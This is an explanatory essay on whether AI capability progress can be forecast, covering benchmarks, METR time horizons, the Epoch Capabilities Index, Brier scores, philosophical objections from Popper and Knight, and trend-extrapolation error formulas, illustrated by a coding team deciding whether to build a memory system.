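# Whether AI progress can be predicted well enough to guide design choices made today

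## What a capability trajectory is and how it is measured

AI forecasting means estimating what AI systems will be able to do, how soon, and with what effects on the world. It matters most directly to people who must commit to a design before they know the answers. Suppose a team sells a coding assistant in early 2026. In long sessions, the assistant's language model runs out of context window (the amount of text it can take in at once), so the software replaces the earlier part of the session with a summary. The summary omits details such as why a fix failed, and the model tries the same fix again. The team could spend six months building a memory system that stores these details and finds them when the model needs them, or it could wait, guessing that the next model won't have the problem.

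If the weakness persists, a team that waited will have sold an unreliable product for half a year, and if it goes away, a team that spent six months building a fix will have gained little. The weakness is real, and a remedy did arrive. OpenAI's launch post *GPT-6 Astra* describes a new option in Codex, the company's coding agent, that lets the model keep notes from one context window to the next and search earlier windows. A team that had finished its own memory system a month before would have had some reason to regret building it, though perhaps not much, since OpenAI released the option as an experiment.

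A builder is anyone who designs an AI model, a product that uses one, or a safeguard or rule for one. A design choice is a decision about how any of these will work that takes time or money to undo. An official who drafts a rule for models that do not exist yet is in much the same position as the coding team. Both would like to know the capability trajectory, which is the path over time of what the best AI systems can do on a stated measure. The definition includes the measure because the same models, over the same months, can improve enormously on one measure and hardly at all on another.

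### Benchmark scores and saturation

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score and compare AI systems. One of the best known is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on subjects from history to genetics, where random guessing earns 25%. The journalist Timothy B. Lee tracks its scores in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). When MMLU came out in 2020, the best model, GPT-3, scored 43.9%. GPT-4 later reached 86.4%, and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025. Scores more or less stopped rising there because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can legitimately score much above 93%.

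A benchmark is saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates better systems from worse ones. Scores that stop rising near the maximum are therefore not evidence that models have stopped improving. Saturation also hides large differences between models. OpenAI lists six recent models that all score between 92.6% and 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in second place. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, where models carry out tasks through the command line, the same six score between 19.1% and 57.9%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash comes last.

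### The time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, wanted a measure that could compare models released years apart. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues first timed skilled professionals on most of a set of 170 tasks, mainly in software. For most tasks, they defined the task's length as the average time of the successful attempts. Picking the shell script out of four file names takes 3 seconds, looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia 1 minute, writing a script that converts data between formats 56 minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies 8 hours.

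Each model then attempted each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and the researchers estimate h and β separately for each model. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The number β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance of success.

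For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of early 2025, the 50% horizon was 59 minutes and the 80% horizon about 15 minutes. Those two figures imply a β of roughly 1 (in natural logarithms), so the odds of success are about h divided by t. The odds are even on a 59-minute task, about four to one in favour on a 15-minute task, and about four to one against on a four-hour task. The choice between 50% and 80% matters to a builder because a product that fails half the time on hour-long jobs may be worthless, while the same model may be fine on quarter-hour jobs.

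A two-hour time horizon refers to how long a task would take a person, not how long the AI works. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that AI is typically several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes. The 50% success rate that defines the horizon is an average, and a model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times represent competent newcomers without background in the project, who can be much slower than people who know it well. When Kwa and colleagues tried some of METR's own software issues, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code.

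The time horizon also saturates, but in a different way from an exam. When a model starts to solve the hardest tasks in the set, there are no harder tasks to bound its ability from above, and the margin of error grows sharply. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate to something like 8 or 20 hours. Longer tasks would fix this, but one person's attempt at a 160-hour task costs $8,000 at METR's minimum pay of $50 an hour. The scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the step from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for models than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

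### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Models often take different tests, and old models and new ones may share none that is informative about both. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by placing models and benchmarks on one scale. They borrowed the idea from item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. A model has a capability C, a benchmark has a difficulty D, and the score depends on the gap between them:

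score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

The slope α reflects how widely the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an easy benchmark has difficulty 2, a hard one has difficulty 4, and both have a slope of 3. A model with capability 3 scores 95% on the easy benchmark and 5% on the hard one. Its successor, with capability 4, scores almost 100% and 50%. The same improvement in capability adds under 5 points on the easy benchmark, because it is nearly saturated, and about 45 on the hard one.

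C, D and α are not known beforehand, so Ho and colleagues estimated them together by looking for the values that best reproduced 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The method depends on some models having been tested on both old and new benchmarks, because their scores link the two.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, publishes a rescaled and regularly updated version called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which merges many benchmarks into one score per model. Epoch AI says its method adds Bayesian statistics so that the results include estimates of uncertainty. It set the arbitrary units by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only differences between scores are meaningful. When the index came out, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon.

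Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number per model is a simplification. Their fit underpredicts some of Anthropic's Claude models on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and overpredicts several of them on GeoBench, a benchmark that involves images. The overall score would therefore have been a poor guide for someone building a product that has to interpret photographs.

### Pretraining loss

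In the first stage of training a language model, called pretraining, developers have it predict the next piece of text across a huge body of writing. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts unseen text after this stage, so lower is better. To compute it, developers take the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each word or word fragment that actually came next, then average over the whole text. A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in four would have a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39. At one in two, the loss would be about 0.69. Researchers also report this quantity as log-perplexity. Perplexity is the number of equally likely words that would leave a guesser just as unsure, which is four in the first example and two in the second.

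Benchmark scores, the time horizon and the ECI are all based on tasks that a system either completes or fails, but pretraining loss is not. It can therefore show improvement in a model that still scores zero on every hard test. It is also difficult to use, because a builder cannot tell from a drop from 1.39 to 1.30 whether the model can now fix a bug. Pretraining loss leaves out everything developers do after pretraining, including the reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Two losses are comparable only when they are measured on the same text, divided into pieces in the same way.

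### The measures in late 2026

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the ECI in November 2026, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). That is 24 points above GPT-5, and by the old rule of thumb it would mean a time horizon of some 60 hours, nearly five doublings of GPT-5's. METR published new measurements with longer tasks the same month, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays reporting by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Models do less well at work that calls for judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue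 on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

### Forecasts, calibration and the Brier score

A forecast can be a single value, a range, or the probability of an event, and one prediction from January 2026 includes all three. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls estimating the longest 50% time horizon that METR would have measured by the end of the year. The best model then had a horizon of about five hours, and horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year. That trend implied somewhat under 20 hours, but Cotra made a point forecast of 24 because recent doublings looked faster. Cotra's 20th percentile was about 15 hours and the 80th about 40, a range with a 60% chance of containing the true value. The same percentiles implied a 20% chance of a horizon above 40 hours.

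The interval is the part of the forecast a builder needs most and the hardest part to check. If the horizon ends the year at 50 hours, Cotra may have misjudged the odds, or the one-in-five case may have happened. Distinguishing these possibilities requires checking the calibration of a series of forecasts, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about seven in ten of them happen.

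Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful, though. If it rains on 30% of days, someone who announces a 30% chance every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. Forecasters therefore also use the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. For a yes-or-no question, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Lower is better, and the score for a set of forecasts is the average.

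Suppose a forecaster gives 70% to each of ten events and seven of them happen. The average squared error is (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, so the forecaster knew something, but not much. A second forecaster who gave 95% to the same ten events would average about 0.27, which is worse than answering 50% every time, even though both forecasters rated every event more likely than not. This happens because squaring the errors makes a confident miss raise the average far more than a confident hit lowers it.

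### Four things people forecast under one name

People who disagree about "AI progress" may well be forecasting different things. Some forecasts are about scores, such as the highest ECI at the end of 2027. These are the easiest to settle because somebody will publish the number.

Others are about usefulness in real work, meaning whether a system does a job well enough that nobody has to redo it. Scores are evidence of this, but a high score doesn't establish it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for an employee, including the two at the top of the ECI. The gap between scores and usefulness can be very wide. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts ECI-derived time horizons at 80% success at 33 times those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times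 those in Google's.

Forecasts of economic effects, such as changes in employment, wages or output, also depend on causes unrelated to what a model can do, including prices, laws, habits and how fast firms reorganise. A very useful system can leave employment almost unchanged for years. Employers can also cut hiring because of what they expect from AI, before any system does the work.

Finally, people forecast when AI will reach a named milestone. Kwa and colleagues extended their trend and expected AI to reach a time horizon of more than one month (167 working hours) between late 2028 and early 2031. What such a forecast means depends heavily on how the milestone is defined. Here, it means a 50% success rate on self-contained tasks that would take people new to the project more than a month. That is a score on a particular kind of task, and it doesn't establish that AI will be able to do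 month-long projects in practice.

The coding team needs a narrow forecast of usefulness, namely whether some model will, within six months, keep track of a long session in its customers' code. The closest public measure is probably a test of finding the right passage among near-identical ones in a very long text. At lengths of roughly half a million to a million tokens (words or fragments of words), OpenAI reports scores of 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 96.3% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. Even if the team had predicted that increase exactly, it would still have had to judge how closely finding a passage resembles remembering why a fix failed.

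## The argument that nobody knows where AI is going

The coding team might decide that trying to forecast the next model's memory is a waste of time. A common argument would back it up:

1. Further progress in AI depends on discoveries that nobody has made yet.
2. Nobody can foresee a discovery.
3. A plateau (a lasting fall in the rate of progress) is therefore as possible as a run of breakthroughs, and no present sign rules it out.
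4. So no forecast of the capability trajectory deserves any weight.
5. So builders should choose designs by other criteria, such as cost, simplicity or what customers want today.

The sentiment behind the argument is common. *Why Industry Leaders Are Betting on Mutually Exclusive Futures* (Romero, 2025) is subtitled "No one has a clue what comes next for AI", and the blog post *local maximum* (2026) includes the line "I'm confident nobody knows". The more careful versions of the argument do not go as far as the fourth step.

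Carlini (2025), in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, argued for very wide error bars. Carlini, a computer scientist who was about to join Anthropic, would not have been surprised if language models outdid human experts at most economically useful mental work within three to five years, or if they were only cheaper and better in ordinary ways after five. Part of the case is Carlini's own record of treating language models as toys in talks from about 2018 to 2021, even after GPT-3 came out.

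O'Reilly and Loukides, writing for the technology publisher O'Reilly, describe two futures. In one, AI does most of today's mental work within the decade. In the other, it is a "normal technology" that takes decades to spread. They write that they don't know which will happen and don't believe in predicting the future, so they look for strategies that would work in both.

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), Cotra and Narayanan debated how much warning the world will get. Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argued that nobody can usefully reason about a world of entirely AI-run companies. Narayanan said that someone in the 1760s might have prepared for an industrial society but could not have predicted electricity or computers. Cotra feared that AI companies would use their systems mainly to speed up AI research, so that large effects would reach everyone else suddenly.

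### Whether progress waits on discoveries

Some goals for AI depend more on new discoveries than others. *local maximum* quotes Yann LeCun, who holds that today's type of language model will never reach human intelligence. Others with similar views have invested in "world models", systems that learn how the world works from several kinds of sensory input, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026).

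But much past progress came from spending more on existing methods. By Carlini's rough figures, the most expensive training run cost a few tens of thousands of dollars in 2019 and a few tens of millions five years later. The coding team is asking about the next six months, and progress in that time will probably come from methods the labs already have. An official asking when AI will match people at everything has much more reason to worry about discoveries that haven't been made yet.

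### Predicting a discovery and predicting the rate of discovery

The philosopher Karl Popper gave the best-known argument that nobody can foresee discoveries, in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history and that nobody can predict that growth by scientific methods, so nobody can predict the course of history. His main reason for thinking the growth of knowledge unpredictable was that "we cannot know today what we shall only know tomorrow". *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (McDonough, 2021) illustrates the argument with Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation because he could not know what people would later learn about growing food. Similarly, anyone who could fully describe next year's AI training method would already have it.

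If "future knowledge" means what people will know later but don't know now, then by definition nobody has it now, as Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects. We can't infer from this how much of it there will be, or what people can predict without it. Early in the twentieth century, some people predicted television without knowing how to build one. Similarly, a forecaster can expect a model to keep track of a long coding session by next summer without knowing how its developers will achieve this.

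Popper's conclusion was also narrower than the one in the argument about AI. According to McDonough, he exempted predictions that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. He also accepted that trends exist and that watching them can be useful, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains. But he objected that a trend, unlike a law, can change or reverse when the conditions behind it change, so it cannot support an unconditional prediction. This objection justifies putting wide error bars on a forecast based on a trend, but not ignoring the trend.

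Another reply is that discoveries may arrive at a fairly regular rate even when nobody can foresee any one of them. An insurer doesn't know which drivers will crash this year but has a good idea how many will. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) applies this reasoning to AI using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb for estimating the remaining wait from the wait so far. If today is a random moment between two big discoveries, there is a 25% chance that at least three-quarters of the interval has passed, in which case the remaining wait is at most a third of the time already elapsed. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is nine years old, so the chance of an equally large advance within three years is about 25%. The post dates modern deep learning to 2010, so there is also about a 25% chance of an advance that large within about five years.

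The estimated chance of a breakthrough depends heavily on which discoveries someone counts and when the count starts. The post lists the landmark discoveries behind today's chatbots, and its last four dates are 2010, 2017, 2022 and 2024, or about one advance every five years. Starting from the previous entry, in 1967, makes it one every 14 years, because the list has nothing between 1967 and 2010. If advances arrive at random at a steady average rate, the chance of at least one in the next five years is about 66% on the shorter count and about 30% on the longer one. Even so, across that range it would be a mistake for a builder to plan as though a breakthrough were certain or impossible.

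### A possible plateau and a probable one

A plateau is possible, but calling it "as possible" as rapid progress treats two outcomes that could both happen as if they were equally likely. The number of futures someone names doesn't determine how likely each one is. Carlini thought neither extreme was likely and expected something in the middle. O'Reilly and Loukides also think the most probable outcome lies between their two scenarios.

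Current evidence can make some forecasts of AI progress more likely than others, even if it can't settle which is right. In March 2025, Carlini described the early signs to expect from rapid progress and from a plateau. If progress were going to be rapid, researchers should show within a year or two how to train new models on the outputs of current ones, which recent reasoning models had already come close to doing. If progress were going to plateau, there should be more models like OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which Carlini considered only slightly better than GPT-4 on nearly every benchmark.

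Newman (2025), in *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, made a similar list for AGI, defined as AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity. Newman expected that reaching AGI within three or four years would require at least one breakthrough a year as important as reasoning models. In Newman's slow scenario, such breakthroughs come only every few years. People can use this test by counting breakthroughs as they arrive, without having to predict them, although they will disagree about which ones are big enough.

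The 24-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.2 is strong evidence that no plateau began in 2025. GPT-4.5 was therefore a poor guide to the following year and a half. This doesn't rule out a plateau in 2027, and people disagree about how to interpret the existing data. *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026) fits an S-shaped curve to METR's time horizons and finds that growth has already begun to slow.

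### Two meanings of "nobody knows"

Much of the argument's appeal comes from an ambiguity. "Nobody knows where AI is going" can mean that nobody is certain, which is true and hardly anyone denies. It can also mean that nobody's probabilities are better than guesses. Only this much stronger claim would justify giving forecasts no weight. Evidence that nobody is certain doesn't support it, just as uncertainty about whether it will rain next Tuesday doesn't make weather forecasts useless.

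The economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty seems at first to support the stronger claim. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), he used "risk" for cases in which people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances, either by calculation, as with dice, or from past statistics, as with fire insurance. He used "uncertainty" for cases too unusual to form such a group. The course of AI progress falls mostly under uncertainty, because there is only one history of AI and nobody can rerun it repeatedly to see how often progress stalls.

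Knight still saw a role for odds under uncertainty. He thought that someone facing a one-off decision behaves the same way whether or not the odds can be measured, because people turn their opinion into rough odds and act on those as they would on any other probability. He added that even true uncertainties show some regularity when grouped, so a firm that makes many such judgments can expect some of its errors to cancel out. He described businesses as normally operating with partial knowledge.

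Whether the coding team waits or builds the memory system because customers are complaining today, it is assuming something about how long the weakness will last. If it refuses to forecast and chooses "by other criteria", it still relies on that assumption, but nobody examines whether it is likely to be right.

The best case for the stronger claim concerns a different subject, the probability that AI will cause human extinction. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that forecasters have no good way to justify such an estimate. There are no similar past events to draw on, and there is no theory from which to calculate the answer, as there partly is for asteroid impacts. They argue that a forecaster's track record can't justify it either, because no record could show skill at judging such rare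 events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything, except that one never gives a probability below 1%. Somebody would have to check about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster had the better Brier score.

Estimates vary as widely as one would expect if nobody knew where AI was going. In a months-long forecasting tournament in 2022, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the forecasting specialists put it at least a hundred times lower.

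This is a serious objection to using extinction forecasts in public policy, and Narayanan and Kapoor confine it to that use. They add that forecasts may well help companies and other private decision makers. Forecasts about next year's models also meet their own criteria better than extinction forecasts do. Earlier models offer roughly comparable cases, and the forecasts can be checked within months. Because the events aren't rare, a few hundred forecasts can also show a good deal about which forecasters are accurate.

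The people who come closest to saying that nobody knows where AI is going are uncertain, but they still make forecasts and treat some probabilities as better than others. Carlini offered to let a sceptic pick a set of tasks that people find trivial but no model could solve, and gave a 70% chance that models would solve them within a year or two. O'Reilly and Loukides bet that real-world constraints will limit adoption even as the technology advances. Narayanan expects AI's economic effects to build up gradually over decades, and named evidence that would count against this view, such as skills learned in games carrying over to open-ended tasks.

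### Forecasts that change what they describe

A separate argument against relying on forecasts is that they can affect the progress they predict. AI progress depends on what investors, governments and builders decide to do, and those people read forecasts. Astronomers can predict eclipses because the solar system is isolated and repetitive, and because their predictions don't change the moon's orbit.

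Carlini uses the American space programme as an example of a trend that depended on a decision. NASA received 0.1% of the federal budget when it was founded in 1958. Its funding rose tenfold in three years and fourfold in the next four. Its share of the budget then halved within five years, and the moon landings ended in 1972, whereas anyone extrapolating from the earlier growth would have expected a moon base. Someone who understood rocketry perfectly in the mid-1960s could still have predicted the next decade wrongly.

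A forecast can help bring about what it describes. In 1965, Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. He projected the trend ten years ahead, from about 60 components to about 64,000. In *Gordon E. Moore* (Scientific American, 1997), he said he had not cared much about precision, because he only wanted to show that chips would make electronics cheap. The prediction was more accurate than he had imagined, and in 1975 he revised the rate to a doubling every two years.

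By then companies were deliberately trying to keep to the curve. Moore called it a self-fulfilling prophecy, since firms knew they had to stay on the curve to remain competitive and so made the effort. The industry drew up road maps and tried to get its members to commit the resources to follow them. Intel alone was spending about $2.5 billion a year on research and development by 1997. The trade magazine Bits&Chips says the prophecy became a dictate that set the pace.

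Moore's law became more reliable because people responded to it, which is evidence against the view that a response makes a forecast worthless. A software company that ignored the forecast because it thought chip progress was only a matter of human choice would have designed for the wrong computers. But the response also made the forecast depend partly on the industry's willingness to keep paying.

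A forecast can also fail because people act on it. Karl Marx predicted that capitalism would collapse, and McDonough points out that capitalists could read Marx and change their practices to prevent it. A forecast of dangerous AI capabilities could likewise prompt a rule that delays them.

Politics may now matter more to AI's future than technique does. In *Forecasting alpha is running out* (1 December 2026), Nardo compares predictions that Daniel Kokotajlo made in 2021 with what happened. The technical predictions were mostly right, including the progression from chatbots to models that write notes to themselves and then to agents. Kokotajlo was mostly wrong about politics and culture, where he expected a large surge of AI propaganda and an internet split into ideological camps. Nardo sees the same pattern in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and others that predicted China would centralise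 its AI laboratories by mid-2026. The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete independently.

Nardo's evidence comes from two scenarios with the same lead author, so it only weakly supports a general rule. The questions Nardo considers newly important also differ in how directly they affect AI capabilities. A conflict over Taiwan could interrupt the supply of chips and change how capabilities develop. A populist backlash over job losses would affect the society around AI more than its capabilities, at least until the backlash produced laws. Bad political forecasting matters less to a builder who only wants to know what next spring's model can do than it does to an official.

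Forecasters can account for people's choices by making forecasts that are conditional on them, as Popper allowed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the coding team puts the chance of a model with good enough memory within six months at 70% if investment in AI keeps growing and 30% if it collapses. If the team thinks growth has an 80% chance of continuing, its overall estimate is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62%. If it has no idea what investors will do, it can still put its estimate between 30% and 70%.

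*AI 2027* has this form too, with one branch in which the leading laboratories coordinate on their pace and one in which they don't. Nardo counts the branching as a loss of precision, but it could equally make the forecast more honest, because a single path would have hidden a guess about politics inside what looked like a technical forecast. Branching only helps if the forecaster has some idea how the condition affects the outcome, and the overall range of predictions stays wide until someone can say which condition will hold.

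Who makes the choice also matters. When OpenAI considers whether its coding agent should keep notes between context windows, it is partly deciding and partly predicting. The coding team has no such influence, so, like most builders, it has to estimate other people's decisions as one more uncertainty.

### What the evidence has to settle

A weaker version of the argument still holds. For some quantities, forecasts beyond a certain point in the future are no better than guesses, so builders should not rely on them. Finding out whether that point is three months or ten years away requires evidence rather than philosophical argument.

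The guess has to be specific for anyone to run the test. For yes-or-no questions it might be 50% every time. For a trajectory it might be that nothing will change or, as a tougher standard, that last year's rate of progress will continue. A forecaster's skill is then

skill = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score / Brier score of the guess)

A perfect forecaster has a skill of 1, and one who does no better than the baseline guess has a skill of 0. The forecaster who said 70% ten times has a Brier score of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%, which gives a skill of 0.16. The forecaster who said 95% has a skill below 0.

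Skill at forecasting one kind of question is weak evidence of skill at another. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a forecaster who is excellent at calling elections and then announces that aliens will land within the year. Questions about AI differ less than that, but someone very good at one could still be no help with another. The coding team needs to know whether one weakness will last another six months. An official drafting a rule that takes effect in three years needs a forecast that reaches six times as far and probably also has to cover what companies and governments do with the models.

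## Extrapolating a trend and how fast the error grows

The simplest way to forecast an AI capability is to measure how fast it has been improving and assume that rate will continue. The forecast is of little use without a rough estimate of its likely error, and of how much larger that error is at three years than at six months.

### Why a trend can be steadier than its parts

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab makes 100 small improvements to its models in a year. Each adds 1 point to a score on average, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 1 point. Some add nothing and a few add three points, so the effect of any one improvement is hard to predict. The expected total for the year is 100 points. If the improvements are independent, the standard deviation of that total is only √100 × 1 = 10 points, because gains above and below the average largely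 cancel out. The uncertainty is therefore 10% of the expected total, compared with 100% for a single improvement.

The cancelling depends on the improvements being largely independent. If they all depend partly on the same budget or the same supply of chips, they tend to fall short together. A correlation of just 0.2 between each pair would raise the standard deviation of the total from 10 points to about 46. The cancelling also fails if one discovery supplies half of a year's progress, because the trend is then only as regular as such discoveries are.

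### Farmer and Lafond's error formula

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested how well extrapolation would have worked for 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, DNA sequencing, polystyrene and Japanese beer. They tracked the cost of one unit of each, and used the natural logarithm of the cost so that a steady percentage fall would appear as a straight line. They modelled it as a random walk with drift:

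y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y(t) is the log cost in year t, μ is the average yearly change (the drift), and n(t) is a random shock. In a random walk, a shock shifts the whole future path, whereas the more usual method, which fits a straight line through all the data, expects the cost to return to the line the next year. The random-walk forecast therefore starts from today's log cost and adds the average yearly change over the last m years once for each year ahead.

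Such a forecast can go wrong in two ways. New shocks accumulate, and their contribution to the squared error grows in proportion to τ, the number of years ahead. The estimated drift is also a little off, because it comes from only m noisy years, and the forecaster repeats that mistake every year. Its contribution grows with τ squared, but shrinks with more past data. Farmer and Lafond combined the two:

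average of (error / K)² = (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

K is the standard deviation of the yearly changes over the same m years. The fraction in front corrects for having to estimate K from so few of them. Taking the square root gives the typical error in multiples of K:

| Years of past data | 1 year ahead | 5 years ahead | 10 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 7.7 |
| 16 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 4.3 |

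For solar panels, K was 0.15. With 16 years of data, the typical error is about 18% one year ahead and a factor of 1.9 ten years ahead. While the forecast horizon τ is well below the m years of data, the error grows roughly with the square root of τ. Once τ exceeds m, the error in the estimated drift dominates, and the total error grows almost in proportion to τ.

To check the formula, Farmer and Lafond pretended to be in each past year in turn. They estimated the drift from the previous five yearly changes, made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, and compared them with what happened. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but were typically about 40% larger. Farmer and Lafond attribute this to correlated shocks, since a year of unusually fast progress tended to be followed by another. They added a correction for this, but chose its size to match the errors. Forecasts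 based on longer records were more accurate, at least up to the 16 years they tried. More than 11 years ahead, where data were scarce, progress tended to be slower than forecast.

Some of the trends in Farmer and Lafond's data broke, as Popper warned trends can. The measured errors include the resulting misses, and the two conclude that the breaks were neither large nor common enough to make forecasting hopeless. In 2015 they made a forecast for solar panels that would be very useful to an energy company. They predicted that costs would probably keep falling by about 10% a year, with a roughly 5% chance that panels would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013.

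AI is harder to forecast than this record suggests. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including nuclear power and crude oil, because their costs had not clearly fallen over the whole period. A forecaster in the middle of the period could not have known which ones to drop. The technologies that improved faster were also noisier. DNA sequencing improved fastest. Its log cost fell by 0.84 a year, and its K was 0.83, more than five times that of solar panels. A time horizon that doubles every seven months grows by 1.19 a year on the same scale, faster than any of the 53 technologies they kept.

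Some forecasts extrapolate from production instead of time. Wright's law, for example, relates a product's cost to the total number of units ever made. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when a forecast based on time was wrong, one based on production was usually wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount. Switching from time to production therefore usually does little to reduce the error, and agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent.

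### Scaling laws

AI developers have an input of their own, which is compute, the number of calculations they spend on training. Pretraining loss falls smoothly as compute rises, following a power law that they call a scaling law:

L(C) = c + a × C^(−b)

L is the loss, C is the compute, and c is a floor that no amount of compute can lower, because some of what people write is unpredictable. The exponent b sets how fast the rest of the loss shrinks as compute grows. Jared Kaplan and colleagues reported an exponent of about 0.05 for language models in 2020. At that value, ten times the compute removes 11% of the loss above the floor, and a thousand times removes 29%.

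The best-known success is described in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. OpenAI trained a series of small models by the same method, each with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted a curve of this form to their losses. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used the curve to predict the model's final loss on a body of the company's own code, and the prediction was very accurate.

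OpenAI controlled the experiment whose result it was predicting, so it knew how much compute it would use and kept the method the same. An outsider doesn't know how much compute next year's models will use or whether the method will change, and the law predicts loss from compute, not from the date. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Extending the first line by nine months gives a fall of under 0.02, while the second line gives a fall of about 0.12.

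### Why loss is a poor guide to particular abilities

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that progress in predicting text is the key to understanding how AI advances. The post also published the company's text-prediction losses, which fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics (overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026). The mathematics is easy to place on this curve in hindsight, but Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss (Don't Worry About the Vase, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026).

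Steady improvement can produce a sudden leap in the tasks a model completes, because many tasks fail if the model makes too many mistakes. Suppose a job takes 50 steps, and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes the job 0.5% of the time. At 99% per step, it finishes 61% of the time, and at 99.9%, 95%. Someone who watched only finished jobs would see almost nothing and then a leap, although each improvement cut the rate of mistakes by the same factor of ten. Knowing the rate for single steps helps explain the leap, but the leap is still hard to forecast because a small error in that rate can greatly change the result. A forecaster who expects 98% per step when the truth is 99% will predict a success rate of 36% instead of 61%.

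The leap also depends on how the tester scores the task. If each correct step earns credit, the same three models score 90%, 99% and 99.9%, with no dramatic jump. A researcher may prefer that measure because it is easier to extrapolate, but the coding team's customers care about the finished job.

Scores on multiple-choice tests are harder to extrapolate because they depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers as well as the right one. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 10% and the most probable wrong answer 8%, so it picks the right one. Its successor gives them 20% and 25%, so it picks the wrong one, even though the loss on the right answer has fallen from 2.30 to 1.61.

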